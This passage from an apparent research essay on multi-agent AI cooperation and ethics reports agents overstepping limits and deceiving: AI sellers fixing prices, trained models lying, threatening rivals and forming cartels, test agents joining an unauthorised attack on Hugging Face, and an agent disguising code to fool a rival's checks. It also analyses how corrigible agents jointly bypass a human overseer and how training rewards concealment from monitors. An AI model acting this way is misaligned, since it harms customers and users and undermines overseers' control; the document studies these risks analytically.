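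In the three-way conflict, at least one agent running on an older model understood its rival quite well. An Opus 4.6 agent planned to disguise its Rust program as the TypeScript version so that the rival's automatic checks would leave it alone. The plan required knowing what the rival was trying to do and what would fool it. The agent used that knowledge to win, but gave no sign of caring about the rival's goals or considering that the rival's task might be as legitimate as its own. A single plan can't show how common this was, but "inability" is too simple a description of what went wrong.

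The newer models could recognise a conflict of instructions, since Mythos 5 agents nearly always reached a truce without anyone telling them about each other. But they often used this ability only after locking the other agents out, which fits Anthropic's view that the models lack the disposition rather than the ability.

To help find out why the older models fought, researchers could tell the agents at the start that others might be working on the same program under different instructions. If the agents then stopped fighting, they could already recognise other agents and needed only a reminder. If they kept fighting, the researchers could ask them to predict what the others would do next. Agents that predicted well and still fought would understand their rivals but give their rivals' goals too little weight. Neither a reminder nor better theory of mind would be enough to fix that.

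## When does cooperation between agents harm everyone else?

Agents that understand each other and give weight to each other's goals can still harm people outside their agreement. Members of a cartel need the same skills as members of a team. They have to understand what the others want, agree on a price, make promises the others can rely on and deal with anyone who cheats. Similarly, an agent that can predict how a partner learns can use this to cooperate with the partner or extort it, and an agent that knows what a partner believes can inform or deceive it.

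### Price-fixing without instructions

In its August 2026 study, Anthropic had between three and eight agents play rival sellers in a pricing game. All paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. In the textbook version of this game, called Bertrand competition, customers buy from whoever charges least, so sellers who meet only once undercut each other until the price falls to cost. When Anthropic's agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent pointed out that everyone paid 10 wholesale and that a price war would hurt them all, and by round 3 the agents had explicitly agreed on price floors.

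Suppose there are four such sellers and 100 customers who each want one item. The most that each customer will pay varies evenly from 10 to 20. If the sellers compete, the price falls to about 10 and everyone buys. If they agree on 15, only 50 customers buy, and each pays 5 more than before, so 250 passes from customers to sellers. The other 50 go without an item they valued at an average of 2.50 more than its cost, which is a loss of 125. The customers lose 375 in total, and the sellers gain only 250.

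The sellers also face a social dilemma among themselves. Each earns 62.50 per round at the agreed price, but a seller that charged slightly less than 15 would attract all 50 customers and earn almost 250. If the others then cut their prices to cost for good, three rounds of lost profit would cancel out the cheat's gain. A seller should therefore keep to the agreement if it values each round's profit at least three-quarters as much as the previous round's. With three sellers the threshold is two-thirds, and with eight it is seven-eighths, so a larger cartel needs more patient members. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) shows in a model of repeated pricing that differences in patience also make high prices harder to sustain, because the least patient seller is the most tempted to undercut.

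When Anthropic removed every direct channel between the agents, they still used a public listings board to match each other's prices to the penny. Anthropic counts this as collusion, but matching prices don't prove it, because competing sellers with equal costs would also charge the same price. To tell collusion from competition, we need to know how far the price stayed above 10, which Anthropic doesn't report.

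Other research makes silent collusion plausible. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a 2020 study by Calvano and colleagues in which simple reinforcement learners, which knew only their own past payoffs, learned to keep prices above the competitive level. They punished a seller that undercut the others, then returned to the high price. There is also evidence from local German petrol markets with two competing firms, where margins rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

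### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures of groups of agents into three kinds. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents with partly different goals miss an outcome that would leave some of them better off and none worse off. In collusion, agents cooperate, as the sellers did, where people want them to compete.

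*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* demonstrates miscoordination with two driving agents. One was trained to move right for emergency vehicles, as in the United States, and the other to move left, as in India. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. Both agents had the goal of letting the emergency vehicle through, and each followed a rule that works when everyone shares it.

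The pricing game shows how much these categories depend on whose interests count. A price war is a conflict if only the sellers count, because all four would earn more at 15, but the low price is not a failure if the customers count too, because raising it would make them worse off. This dependence is also a difficulty for any theory that treats ethics as coordination.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as models get better at communicating and reasoning about others. They warn that conflict and collusion could get worse, because the agents' own goals may differ from what people want. More capable agents could then be better at bringing about outcomes people don't want.

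### How training can replace one failure with another

Developers can try to prevent these failures by changing what they reward. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson's August 2026 analysis for the Cooperative AI Foundation, considers three ways to train agents in groups and the problems each might cause.

| What earns reward | What agents may learn | Likely problems |
|---|---|---|
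| The team's success | To defer to other agents and communicate in shorthand | Collusion, and messages that people can't easily read |
| Each agent's contribution to the team | To exaggerate their own work, hide it from colleagues or let others do the rest | Deception and free-riding within the team |
| Success against rivals | To exploit others and hold on to their own goals | Conflict, and resistance to correction |

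An agent that has learned to defer to its team may drop its user's task when a group of agents asks it to. A developer could train it to ignore such requests, but it might then insist on its own instructions, like the agents that fought over the Python program. Adding another model to watch for bad behaviour may not help. Anderson warns that if the behaviour still earns a high reward, agents have an incentive to hide it better or to collude against the monitor.

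Competitive training can also produce collusion. After Anthropic trained Claude to resist hostile agents, the model lied, threatened rivals, refused to pay refunds and formed illegal cartels in Vending Bench Arena, a business simulation. Cartels are profitable, so an agent that learns to pursue profit aggressively has reason to form one. But Anthropic thought training on business tasks had also contributed. The behaviour disappeared when the company left this training out for Claude Opus 4.8, but this doesn't show how much each part contributed. Most of Anderson's other predictions come from reasoning about incentives, and nobody yet knows how strong these effects would be in practice.

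### Do agents follow their peers?

METR found that when OpenAI's test agents attacked Hugging Face, over 90% of those active on their shared message board while the attack was gathering pace soon joined in. Many recognised that this was outside their task, and one reasoned that it should continue partly because its peers were doing the same. Some agents refused to take part, but METR found none that tried to alert a human. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) lists agents adopting each other's goals among the causes. OpenAI believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training agents to work together.

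The group's effect on its members is less clear. Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the board unless already looking for ways to cheat, so their peers may have given them an excuse more than a motive. METR used AI tools to classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. The tools classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring system and 21 as wanting to help their peers or the group. METR did not check these classifications closely, and an agent may have believed the attack would help it only because other agents said so. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare agents that saw the board with agents that had the same impossible tasks but did not see it.

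Controlled experiments give a clearer measure of peer influence, though on much simpler questions. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, showed 12 models the answers of seven peers who all made the same mistake. The models switched from their own answer to the peers' wrong one 13.3% of the time when the peers had no group label. This rose to 16.7% when the peers belonged to the model's own group and fell to 7.6% when they belonged to another. Some of the group labels were arbitrary, such as "blue" and "green".

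One correct dissenter makes people much less likely to follow a wrong majority, but did not have this effect on the models. When the dissenter came from another group, the models followed their own group's wrong answer more often, 21.4% of the time. Asking the models to reason before answering was more effective. It halved the rate at which they followed unlabelled peers' wrong answers, to 6.7%, and removed most of the effects of group membership. But OpenAI's agents reasoned at length and still joined the attack. Unlike models answering test questions, they had something to gain.

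### When agents accept correction alone but not together

A group of agents can also escape human control without any agent persuading another. AI safety researchers call an agent corrigible if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that agents that are each corrigible alone can form a group that isn't corrigible.

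They start from an earlier model with one agent, which can act, wait for a person's approval or switch itself off. The agent doesn't know how good its action would be, so waiting is useful because the person can stop a bad one. But the person sometimes makes mistakes. An agent that is confident enough in its own judgement will therefore act without asking. If its estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², it waits when

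|μ| ≤ σ²/2β

where β measures how error-prone the person is. With σ² and β both equal to 1, the agent waits if μ is between −0.5 and 0.5. At this level of error, a person approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time.

Now suppose two agents each control an advertising campaign, and the same manager oversees both. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. Since 0.48 is below the threshold, either agent would wait if the other were switched off. If both campaigns run, the first gets 40% of the budget and the second gets 60%, so the result is 0.4 times the first campaign's value plus 0.6 times the second's. The table shows what each agent expects, with agent 1's figure first.

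| | Agent 2 acts | Agent 2 waits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 acts | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 |

Agent 1 does better by acting than by waiting, whatever agent 2 does. Agent 2 can predict this, and its best reply is to act too. So both bypass the manager, although each would expect a better result if both waited. An agent that waits risks letting the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent thinks will lose money. Neither agent objects to oversight as such, and they haven't conspired against the manager.

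Agrawal and colleagues show that this problem disappears if the values of the two actions add up. Each agent then contributes the same amount whatever the other does, so an agent that would wait alone also waits in the group. But a small departure from additivity can bring the problem back. An agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 would wait alone, but if running both campaigns adds a bonus of 0.15, its contribution when the other agent acts rises to 0.55, and it acts too.

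The model leaves out much of what real agents can do. Its agents choose simultaneously, can't communicate and never revise their beliefs. In the advertising example, they might stop disagreeing if they could compare evidence. The preference for waiting was also slight, at 0.49 against 0.48 for acting.

Communication between AI systems could strengthen or weaken human oversight. In an earlier version of the paper, Agrawal and colleagues describe two countries whose AI systems detect the same cyber threat. Each system gets a payoff of 6 if both wait for human approval and 3 if both act without it. If only one acts, it gets 4 and the other gets 2. A system should wait unless it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to act. If the two could reassure each other that they would wait, cooperation would keep people in control. In the Hugging Face incident, however, cooperation helped the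 agents get around the limits people had set.

### Can developers favour the helpful abilities?

One proposal is to develop abilities that help agents cooperate more than they help them do harm, but it is hard to tell which of the main candidates qualify. Communication could help the two countries' systems avoid acting rashly, but it also let Anthropic's sellers agree on price floors. Binding commitments can make threats believable as well as promises to cooperate.

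The ability to recognise unreliable sources is a better candidate because it mainly protects the agent that has it. But a cartel could also use it to catch a member that lies about its sales. An agent can also become too suspicious. Anthropic notes that more scepticism would help its models resist a lying scout but make them less willing to believe a colleague who holds the one fact that should change the group's decision.

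Research on conformity has found the same tension. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that, across 23 models, methods that made models resist wrong peers generally made them less open to right ones. Reasoning improved both resistance and openness on questions the models could work out themselves, but the trade-off remained on two other sets of questions, including one that tests factual recall. Reasoning was therefore the kind of ability the proposal describes, but only on some tasks.

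Developers could test for this directly by measuring the effect of each new ability in two sets of games, one where cooperation between the agents benefits outsiders and one where it harms them, as a cartel harms its customers. An ability would be worth favouring if it improved results in the first set much more than it increased the harm in the second. The findings would hold only for games like those in the test, and a model might use the ability differently once it had other skills to combine it with.

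It may be easier to separate helpful agreements from harmful ones than to separate the abilities behind them. Courts already distinguish between agreements when they enforce a contract to deliver goods but not one to fix prices. Applying the same rule to agents would make it harder for them to rely on a formal cartel agreement, but it wouldn't stop sellers that can keep prices high by watching a public listings board.

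## Can ethics be understood as a means of coordination?

A court that enforces a delivery contract but not a price-fixing agreement applies a standard that neither agreement contains. One view of ethics holds that this standard also comes from cooperation, but among a larger group of people. *Red Button, Blue Button* (Agarwal, 2026), an essay for the AI laboratory Softmax, defends a version of this view, starting from a poll that the writer Tim Urban posted on Twitter in April 2026.

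In the poll, everyone in the world must privately press a red or a blue button. If more than half press blue, everyone survives. If fewer than half do, only the people who pressed red survive. Blue won, according to Pirate Wires' *Which button would you press*. An earlier version came from a Twitter user's 12-year-old son, and 64.9% of its 68,774 voters chose blue, according to Know Your Meme. In YouGov's *Button-Pushing Hypothetical* (2026), 64% of 562 American adults chose blue, 19% chose red and 17% weren't sure.

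### Why red looks like the rational choice

Suppose that 101 people vote, including you. The result depends on what the other 100 do.

| Blue votes among the other 100 | If you press red | If you press blue |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 49 | You live, and any blue voters die | You die, along with any other blue voters |
| Exactly 50 | You live, and the 50 blue voters die | Everyone lives |
| 51 to 100 | Everyone lives | Everyone lives |

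For your own survival, red weakly dominates blue, meaning it is never worse and sometimes better. If everyone reasons this way and presses red, everyone survives.

But people may not all reason this way. If 10% press blue, 10% of the population dies, and if 49% press blue, 49% dies. Agarwal points out that everyone survives only if every person presses red or more than half press blue. The second leaves far more room for mistakes. Small children, for example, might press blue without considering dominance, and they would die if most people pressed red.

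Agarwal says the dominance argument holds even if you value other people's lives above your own. In a footnote, Agarwal admits an exception when the others are evenly split, but says red is still better on average under most beliefs about how people will vote. This gives too little weight to the deciding vote. Suppose there are 100 other voters, you value all lives equally, and you think every number of blue votes from 0 to 100 among the others is equally likely. If you press blue, you die in 50 of the 101 cases and save 50 other people in one case. The expected loss and the expected gain are both 50/101 of a life, so neither button is better. With more voters, your vote is less likely to decide the result but would save more people if it did, and the two effects cancel out.

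Which button is better can therefore depend on what you believe about the others. Suppose you expect 64% of a large population to press blue, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Pressing blue then saves about 0.08 lives on average and carries a 0.3% risk of death. If you expect 36% instead, pressing blue saves the same number on average, but you will almost certainly die. This supports Agarwal's broader point that the hard part is predicting the population you belong to. For someone who wants everyone to live, the best choice is usually to vote with the expected majority.

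### What language models choose

Agarwal also describes how Claude, ChatGPT and Grok answered the poll. Models that answered quickly often leaned towards blue, while those that reasoned longer more often chose red, citing the dominance argument. Agarwal suggests that human text and training for helpfulness give models "cached social policies", such as not abandoning people who trusted the group. Training on mathematics and code then teaches them to ignore the story and look for the best move. But Agarwal says the evidence is inconclusive, because models can adopt many personas and small changes in wording change their answers.

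*Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026) measured how much the wording matters. It gave 82 models two versions of the problem with the same consequences, labelling the safe option A and the cooperative one B. The first version said that the model would survive if it chose A, and would die if it chose B and fewer than half of people did the same. Models chose B in 4.3% of trials. The second version said that everyone would survive if more than half chose B, and models chose B in 68.8% of trials. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the DeepSeek models rose only from 25% to 35%.

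Each model answered each version 20 times, at a setting that makes repeated answers very similar. The effective sample is therefore closer to 82 models than to 3,280 separate answers, but the gap is still much too large to be chance. A comparison of quick and slow reasoning would need to use several wordings to support Agarwal's explanation.

It can be reasonable to change one's answer with the wording. If every voter sees the same version, a wording that frightens people away from B also makes B more dangerous. A voter who expects this should choose A, and can choose B when the wording encourages others to choose it. One-word answers can't show whether any of the models reasoned like this.

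YouGov asked a second group of Americans about yellow and purple buttons. Yellow, which replaced blue, got 62%, so the colours made little difference overall. But a hypothetical poll can't show what people would do if their lives were at stake. Agarwal notes that people who choose blue may partly want to look good.

### Ethics as a technology

Agarwal describes ethics as a technology of "multiplayer cooperation". On this view, ethics does more than rank individual actions. It makes agents predictable to one another and keeps cooperation going when they have different information. Agarwal lists six marks of a useful norm:

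- It is legible, so others can predict what you will do.
- It is teachable, even to weaker agents.
- It extends to new situations in ways others can foresee, though it may not give the best result every time.
- It is robust, so a small change in conditions or in who takes part doesn't cause a disaster.
- It is corrigible, meaning that it can change as the population learns.
- It is incentive-compatible, so it doesn't require everyone to be a saint.

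A norm of pressing blue is robust because almost half the population can break it without anyone dying, whereas under a norm of pressing red, every mistake kills someone. But people have less incentive to follow the blue norm. If everyone else presses blue, you survive whichever button you press, so self-interest gives you no reason to press blue yourself. The norm needs other support, such as concern for others or a wish to be someone they can rely on.

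Agarwal's ideal agent would model others "as agents, not obstacles" and track shared success states as they change. It would also make itself understandable, accept correction and help keep future disagreements survivable. Agarwal compares this with marriage, where the vows matter, but a couple who kept only to their first understanding of them would fail because people change. Similarly, a machine that kept following people's 2026 preferences would eventually serve them badly.

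### Explaining morality and justifying it

Philosophers have long connected morality with cooperation, but for two different purposes. Some use cooperation to explain why people have moral rules. Others use it to try to justify the rules by showing why someone should follow them. Explaining a practice doesn't necessarily justify it. For example, a historian could explain why gentlemen once fought duels without giving anyone a reason to fight one.

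In *Of the origin of justice and property* (1740), Hume explained rules about property as conventions. People care most about themselves and those close to them, and there aren't enough goods to satisfy everyone. Each person sees that they would benefit from leaving other people's possessions alone if others did the same, and each knows that the others see this too. They don't need to promise anything, just as two people rowing a boat can keep time without a contract. A single just act may do harm, as when someone returns a fortune to a miser, but everyone benefits from the practice as a whole. Hume thought that self-interest led people to set up these rules, and that sympathy explains why they also disapprove of injustice that doesn't affect them.

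In *Convention* (1969), David Lewis developed Hume's idea with game theory. He defined a convention as one of several possible solutions to a recurring coordination problem, such as driving on the right. Everyone follows it, expects others to follow it, and prefers that everyone follow it as long as almost everyone does. All of this is common knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) describes Lewis's argument that conventions tend to become norms, because someone who breaks one acts against their own preferences and everyone else's, which gives others grounds for reproach. Margaret Gilbert replied that this is only a tendency, since rational agents could follow a convention without thinking that anyone ought to.

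Lewis's definition also leaves out many moral rules. Robert Sugden argued that rules of property can be conventions even though they settle conflicts of interest. When I insist on keeping what I have, I want you to give way, not to insist too.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to justify morality by deriving moral principles from the choices of rational, self-interested people, as Margaret Moore explains. If the argument works, even someone who cares about nobody else has a reason to be moral. Gauthier argues that a rational person would become a "constrained maximiser", who keeps fair agreements with people likely to keep them too, even when cheating would bring a greater benefit, rather than a "straightforward maximiser", who cheats whenever it is advantageous.

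The argument depends on how well people can read each other. Let *r* be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. Two of them recognise each other and cooperate with probability *p*, and otherwise both defect. A constrained maximiser mistakenly trusts a straightforward one with probability *q*. With the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, constrained maximisers do better when

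*p*/*q* > (1 + 3*r*)/2*r*

If half the population is constrained, *p* has to be more than 2.5 times *q*, and if only a tenth is, more than 6.5 times. Better theory of mind would therefore strengthen Gauthier's case if it helped people spot cheats, but weaken it if it helped cheats pass as honest.

Gauthier also requires that nobody improve their starting position in the bargaining by making others worse off than they would have been without any dealings. This rules out threats like the one in the computing-time example, where A gained an hour by threatening to disrupt B's other work.

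In *Natural Justice* (2005), the economist Ken Binmore tries to explain why people have a sense of fairness. A society usually has many stable ways to share the benefits of cooperation, and he argues that the sense of fairness evolved to help people choose one without fighting. In his account, people judge what is fair by imagining that they don't know which position they will occupy and looking for an arrangement they could accept in any position. He doesn't think this gives fairness any authority beyond human practice.

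Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse (2019) tested another explanation in *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, using anthropologists' records of 60 societies. They looked for moral judgements about seven kinds of behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed resources fairly and respecting prior possession. Of 962 judgements, 961 were positive. The exception came from Chuuk in Micronesia, where people admired open theft as a sign of dominance.

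This is good evidence that people widely approve of cooperation. It doesn't show that all morality is about cooperation, because the researchers searched for these seven kinds of behaviour and could have missed others, such as rules about purity. It also can't show that people are right to approve. Deference to superiors is one of the seven, and many people now think some traditional forms of it are unjust.

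Agarwal's essay explains what norms do, but it also says which norms are useful and recommends the kind of agent that developers should create. This recommendation needs an argument that the norms both sustain cooperation and are good for the people they affect.

### Living with disagreement

Agreement may be less important than some of these theories suggest. In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) reject the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on one set of values. They expect people to keep disagreeing about, for example, whether fairness means equal shares or dividing things by need, effort or rank. In their view, courts, traffic laws and habits of compromise keep societies together by managing conflict without removing it.

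They call this approach the appropriateness framework. They judge a machine by whether its behaviour suits its community and situation, and they expect those standards to vary and change. This makes Agarwal's idea of a shared success state easier to apply to people with different values. Two neighbours may never agree on a fair boundary, but both can count it as a success if a court settles the dispute and they can keep living next to each other.

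Leibo and colleagues also warn that people often can't tell which of their rules matter for cooperation, because they punish violations of important and unimportant rules alike. An AI system that ignored every rule it considered pointless might therefore break an important one. But a rule can prevent conflict without being fair. Leibo and colleagues say that stability can come from coercion, the interests of powerful people or inertia, as well as from respect for a fair procedure.

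### People with nothing to offer

In *Of Justice* (1751), Hume imagined a species of rational creatures living among humans, too weak in body and mind to resist or make people feel their resentment. He thought we should treat them gently out of humanity, but we would owe them no justice, and they could have no property that we had to respect. He thought animals were already in this position, and that Europeans had imagined Native Americans to be in it too and had abandoned justice and even humanity towards them. He also wrote that men in many countries had reduced women to something like slavery, although he thought women could usually win a share of society's rights.

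Hume's creatures are a problem for any theory that bases morality on mutual advantage. Suppose A can produce 10 units of food alone, and B, one of these creatures, can neither add to this nor threaten it. Without an agreement, A has all 10 units and B has nothing. An agreement would not produce more food, so A would lose whatever B gained, and a self-interested A would have no reason to agree.

It doesn't help B to reply that the agreement behind morality is hypothetical. Eggers, in *Applied ethics*, points out that modern contractarians such as Gauthier don't require actual consent, so a baby's inability to sign a contract doesn't by itself exclude the baby. But a hypothetical bargainer who thinks only of personal gain would also keep the 10 units.

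A more helpful point is that strong people can become weak. Suppose a rule of decent treatment makes a strong person worse off by 1 unit and a weak person better off by 20. A self-interested person would support the rule if their chance of becoming weak was more than 1 in 21. Agarwal similarly warns that people may one day be the vulnerable ones in a button problem. But this reasoning protects only those whose position the strong might one day be in. It gives people no reason to protect animals, and it would give a machine no reason to protect people if the machine was sure it would stay stronger than them.

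Contractualism, the theory in T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), starts from a different motive, the desire to be able to justify one's actions to others. An act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis for living together. B can reject a rule that leaves B with nothing, and the objection counts even though B can't threaten anyone. Scanlon's theory therefore deals with B much better than Gauthier's does, but it assumes that people already care about justifying themselves to others and doesn't explain why a purely selfish person should.

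Contractualism also has trouble with beings who can't reason about rules. The lecture notes *Contractualism on animals* argue that rational agents who chose rules without any prior moral beliefs about animals would not give animals basic rights. Scanlon considered letting trustees object on behalf of beings who can't speak for themselves. That would help, but someone would first have to decide which beings deserve a trustee.

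### Stable but unjust conventions

Even people who have something to offer can get stuck with an unfair convention. In the earlier version of Chicken, a player who dares gets 5 if the other swerves, and the one who swerves gets 1. If both swerve, each gets 3, and if both dare, each loses 9. Suppose a society has two castes, and whenever members of each meet, the upper-caste player dares and the lower-caste player swerves. Neither can gain by changing alone, because the upper-caste player would get 3 instead of 5 by swerving, and the lower-caste player would lose 9 instead of gaining 1 by daring.

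If they took turns, each would average 3, and the total would still be 6 per meeting. But switching isn't a Pareto improvement, because the upper caste would lose 2 on average. Someone who asked only whether the caste convention was stable and efficient would find nothing wrong with it. People can also learn it easily and predict what others will do, as Agarwal's list requires.

Agarwal acknowledges that human cooperation has produced slavery and factory farming. The best defence of the theory is its requirement that norms be corrigible. A caste rule that silences the people it harms fails this requirement, because it keeps the population from learning what is wrong with it. But this defence works only if those people's complaints count as something to learn from, which the theory has to assume, and if the norm should change in response.

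Gauthier can condemn the caste system if the upper caste got its position by force, because in his theory bargaining is not allowed to start from an advantage gained that way. But it is hard to show a self-interested member of the upper caste why they should accept this restriction. Binmore's account offers less protection. He argues that if people keep using the same fairness procedure for the same problem, their ideas about how to compare each other's gains will gradually adapt until the "fair" result matches what bargaining power would have produced.

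Coordination can also end an unjust convention. If more than one in six lower-caste players dare, upper-caste players do better on average by swerving. A lone rebel loses badly, but an organised group can change what everyone expects. Game theory shows how such a movement could succeed, but the upper caste could use the same calculation to work out how much rebellion it had to suppress.

### Cartels

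Members of a group can also cooperate fairly with one another while harming everyone else. Hume observed in *Of Political Society* that robbers and pirates need rules of justice among themselves, even though they break those rules with the rest of mankind. The price floor in Anthropic's pricing experiment similarly helped the sellers cooperate with one another. A price floor is easy to understand, teach and predict, and patient sellers have a reason to keep to it. Agarwal's six marks measure how well a norm works among those who use it, but none directly measures its effect on outsiders.

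A supporter of the theory could reply that the customers are agents too, so the cartel is a failure to cooperate in a larger group. This is partly right. In the earlier example, the cartel gained 250 and its customers lost 375, compared with competition. The customers could pay the sellers 300 to charge the competitive price, and both sides would be better off than under the cartel. But the customers would still be 300 worse off than if the sellers had never colluded. The theory needs a fair starting point for the negotiation to explain why the customers shouldn't have to pay, and the benefits of cooperation alone don't provide one. Gauthier's condition is meant to supply that starting point.

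The theory that ethics is a means of coordination works best when everyone affected can take part and nobody starts with an unfair advantage. It then explains why people need common rules and why different rules can work equally well. When those conditions aren't met, the theory needs further moral premises about who counts and what they may claim.

### Predicting a person and respecting one

Modelling people as agents doesn't provide those premises by itself, because an agent can treat people's goals and beliefs merely as facts to use. A con artist, for example, has to understand what a victim wants and believes. Similarly, the shaper that Garcia Segura and colleagues trained predicted its partner's learning well enough to leave the partner almost nothing.

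Prediction combined with goodwill isn't respect either. In "Freedom and Resentment" (1962), P. F. Strawson distinguished two attitudes towards other people. In the participant attitude, we argue with someone, feel grateful to them or resent what they do, and expect them to answer for it. In the objective attitude, we see them as someone to manage, treat or train. Doctors may need the objective attitude when a patient is delirious, and may adopt it out of kindness. But someone who took that attitude towards every adult would be managing people even while trying to help them.

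Stephen Darwall's *The Second-Person Standpoint* (2006) explains what is missing with the example of someone standing on your foot. They might move because they think pain is bad and want less of it in the world. They might also move because you have the authority to tell them to. In the second case, your demand is itself a reason to move, and they owe you an answer if they ignore it. You can also use that authority to let them stay.

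The merging car's rule of waiting for a driver who has right of way works the same way. If the driver waves it in, the car may go first, and it also expects the driver to wait.

A simple machine could follow this rule by always waiting for a clear gap, without modelling anyone's mind. It would not violate the driver's right of way, but it couldn't recognise the wave as permission or respond to a complaint. In unfamiliar situations, an agent has to work out what people are claiming and what they have agreed to, which usually requires some theory of mind. Respecting someone is therefore different from modelling them as an agent, though it often requires doing so.

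A defender of ethics as coordination could say that agents will learn to respect claims because others avoid those who don't. This may produce the right behaviour wherever others can see what an agent does and respond to it. Gauthier's constrained maximiser would keep its agreements there, but so would a cheat who feared being caught. An observer would find it hard to tell the two apart in a public setting such as a busy road. A better test would give each a partner who could neither discover a broken agreement nor do anything about it.

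## Can agents be trained to cooperate in the ethical sense?

To cooperate in the ethical sense, an agent would have to keep its word to a partner who could never catch it cheating, and give some weight to the interests of people outside the agreement. Developers could try to produce such an agent by training it among other agents, rewarding it for moral behaviour, or teaching it to reason about what everyone could accept.

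### Learning from life in groups

Softmax, a laboratory founded by Emmett Shear, Adam Goldstein and David Bloomin, wants to raise agents in groups. Its *Align to flourish* calls the aim organic alignment, in which individuals who depend on one another come to share the goal of their group's flourishing. Muscle cells and liver cells, for example, do different work, but both serve the body. Softmax thinks animal packs, families and nations form in much the same way, and that machines could form groups like this too.

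Softmax criticizes hierarchical alignment, in which an AI system follows a person or a set of rules. It argues that this works until the person or the rules are wrong, and that a smarter AI is more likely to be right in those cases. Control therefore works best when AI is weak, which is when people need it least. Complex Systems' *AI alignment, with Emmett Shear* describes Shear's alternative, in which AI systems develop genuine care for their local communities.

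Kinship favours cooperation among the cells of a body, but not among most agents. By Hamilton's rule, a gene for helping others spreads if *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the cost to the helper, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *r* is how closely the two are related. Nearly all the cells in a body descend from one fertilised egg, so *r* is close to 1 and the gene spreads whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. Between full siblings *r* is one half, so the benefit has to be more than twice the cost. Between strangers *r* is about zero, so cooperation needs some other support. Nations and companies get strangers to cooperate, but they use managers, courts and police, so they are poor evidence that a group can cooperate without control.

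A developer can put agents in roughly the position of cells by giving them all the same score. Softmax did this in Cogs vs Clips, the first game in its *Alignment League Benchmark*. Agents called Cogs run a colony on an asteroid and defend it against a rogue swarm, the Clips. The Cogs can communicate only through movement and emojis, so they have to infer what their teammates want and make their own intentions easy to read.

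Softmax puts agents into random teams to find out which ones make their teams do better. Suppose A and B score 12 together, A and C score 10, and B and C score 8. A's teams average 11, B's 10 and C's 9, so A counts as the best teammate, though it may just be faster at gathering resources. Random teams also discourage the private codes that agents trained with their own copies tend to develop. Because teammates share one score, none of them can gain by betraying the others. The game therefore tests coordination, and gives little evidence of how an agent would treat someone it could gain by cheating. Softmax plans later games in which agents have to develop shared goals and play alongside people.

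Agarwal's proposal for Softmax, reinforcement learning from social evolution, goes further. Language models learned some programming by reading code, but Agarwal points out that they became much more reliable once training rewarded them for programs that worked. Similarly, models have read a great deal about cooperation, but may need practice in settings where bargaining, reputation and broken trust have real consequences. Training would reward them for reasoning well about other reasoners and for finding forms of cooperation that last when someone has an incentive to cheat. But while a computer can check whether a program passes its tests, it has no such test for whether a bargain was fair, so designers would have to decide what counts as success and for whom.

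Softmax has published little evidence that its approach works. *Alignment first, intelligence later*, an essay by a researcher Softmax has funded, says that agents in the company's simulations tend to find stable roles, but gives no measurements. Softmax's list of publications, *Essays and research*, includes *Origins of Trust*, an October 2026 essay by Bloomin and Shear about where trust in AI systems comes from, but no experimental paper. The public leagues Softmax runs, in which people and their coding agents compete and cooperate, could eventually supply data.

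The closest experimental support comes from Weis and colleagues, who trained agents among varied partners. The agents learned to cooperate, but they did so by learning to extort each other.

### What would a social environment reward?

Agarwal concedes that life in groups has produced cancer and the risk of nuclear war, as well as slavery and factory farming. Cancer is a direct problem for the analogy with cells, because a cancer cell does well by multiplying at the body's expense. Agarwal also warns that agents in such a world might get better at defecting and hiding their motives.

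Training can reward concealment even when every agent punishes cheats. Suppose two agents are cooperating for 3 points each per round, and one can secretly defect for 5. If its partner finds out, both get 1 point instead of 3 for the next five rounds. The cheat gains 2 points but loses 10 if caught, so cheating is worthwhile when the chance of getting caught is below 20%. Training therefore favours honesty when detection is likely, but it also favours any trick that makes detection less likely. The agent's partners would also be learning to detect these tricks, but they might not stay ahead.

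An agent can also become loyal to the wrong group. Anthropic's agents dropped their users' tasks after losing a contest among themselves, and OpenAI's test agents joined an attack that most of their peers were joining. Agarwal wants agents to remain open to correction by a changing network of people, institutions and other agents. He regards obeying a user or accepting shutdown as important but too narrow. But the members of a network will disagree, and the agent could then choose whose correction to accept.

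Agarwal's main reply is that a world of many agents may be coming anyway, and that even a single dominant AI system would need these skills to deal with people, companies and governments. Agarwal also expects reputation, audits and institutions to restrain agents, much as an immune system restrains cancer. This is a good argument for studying agents in groups before releasing them into one, but a weaker argument for expecting the groups to make them good, since the restraints work by penalising bad behaviour.

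### Rewarding moral behaviour directly

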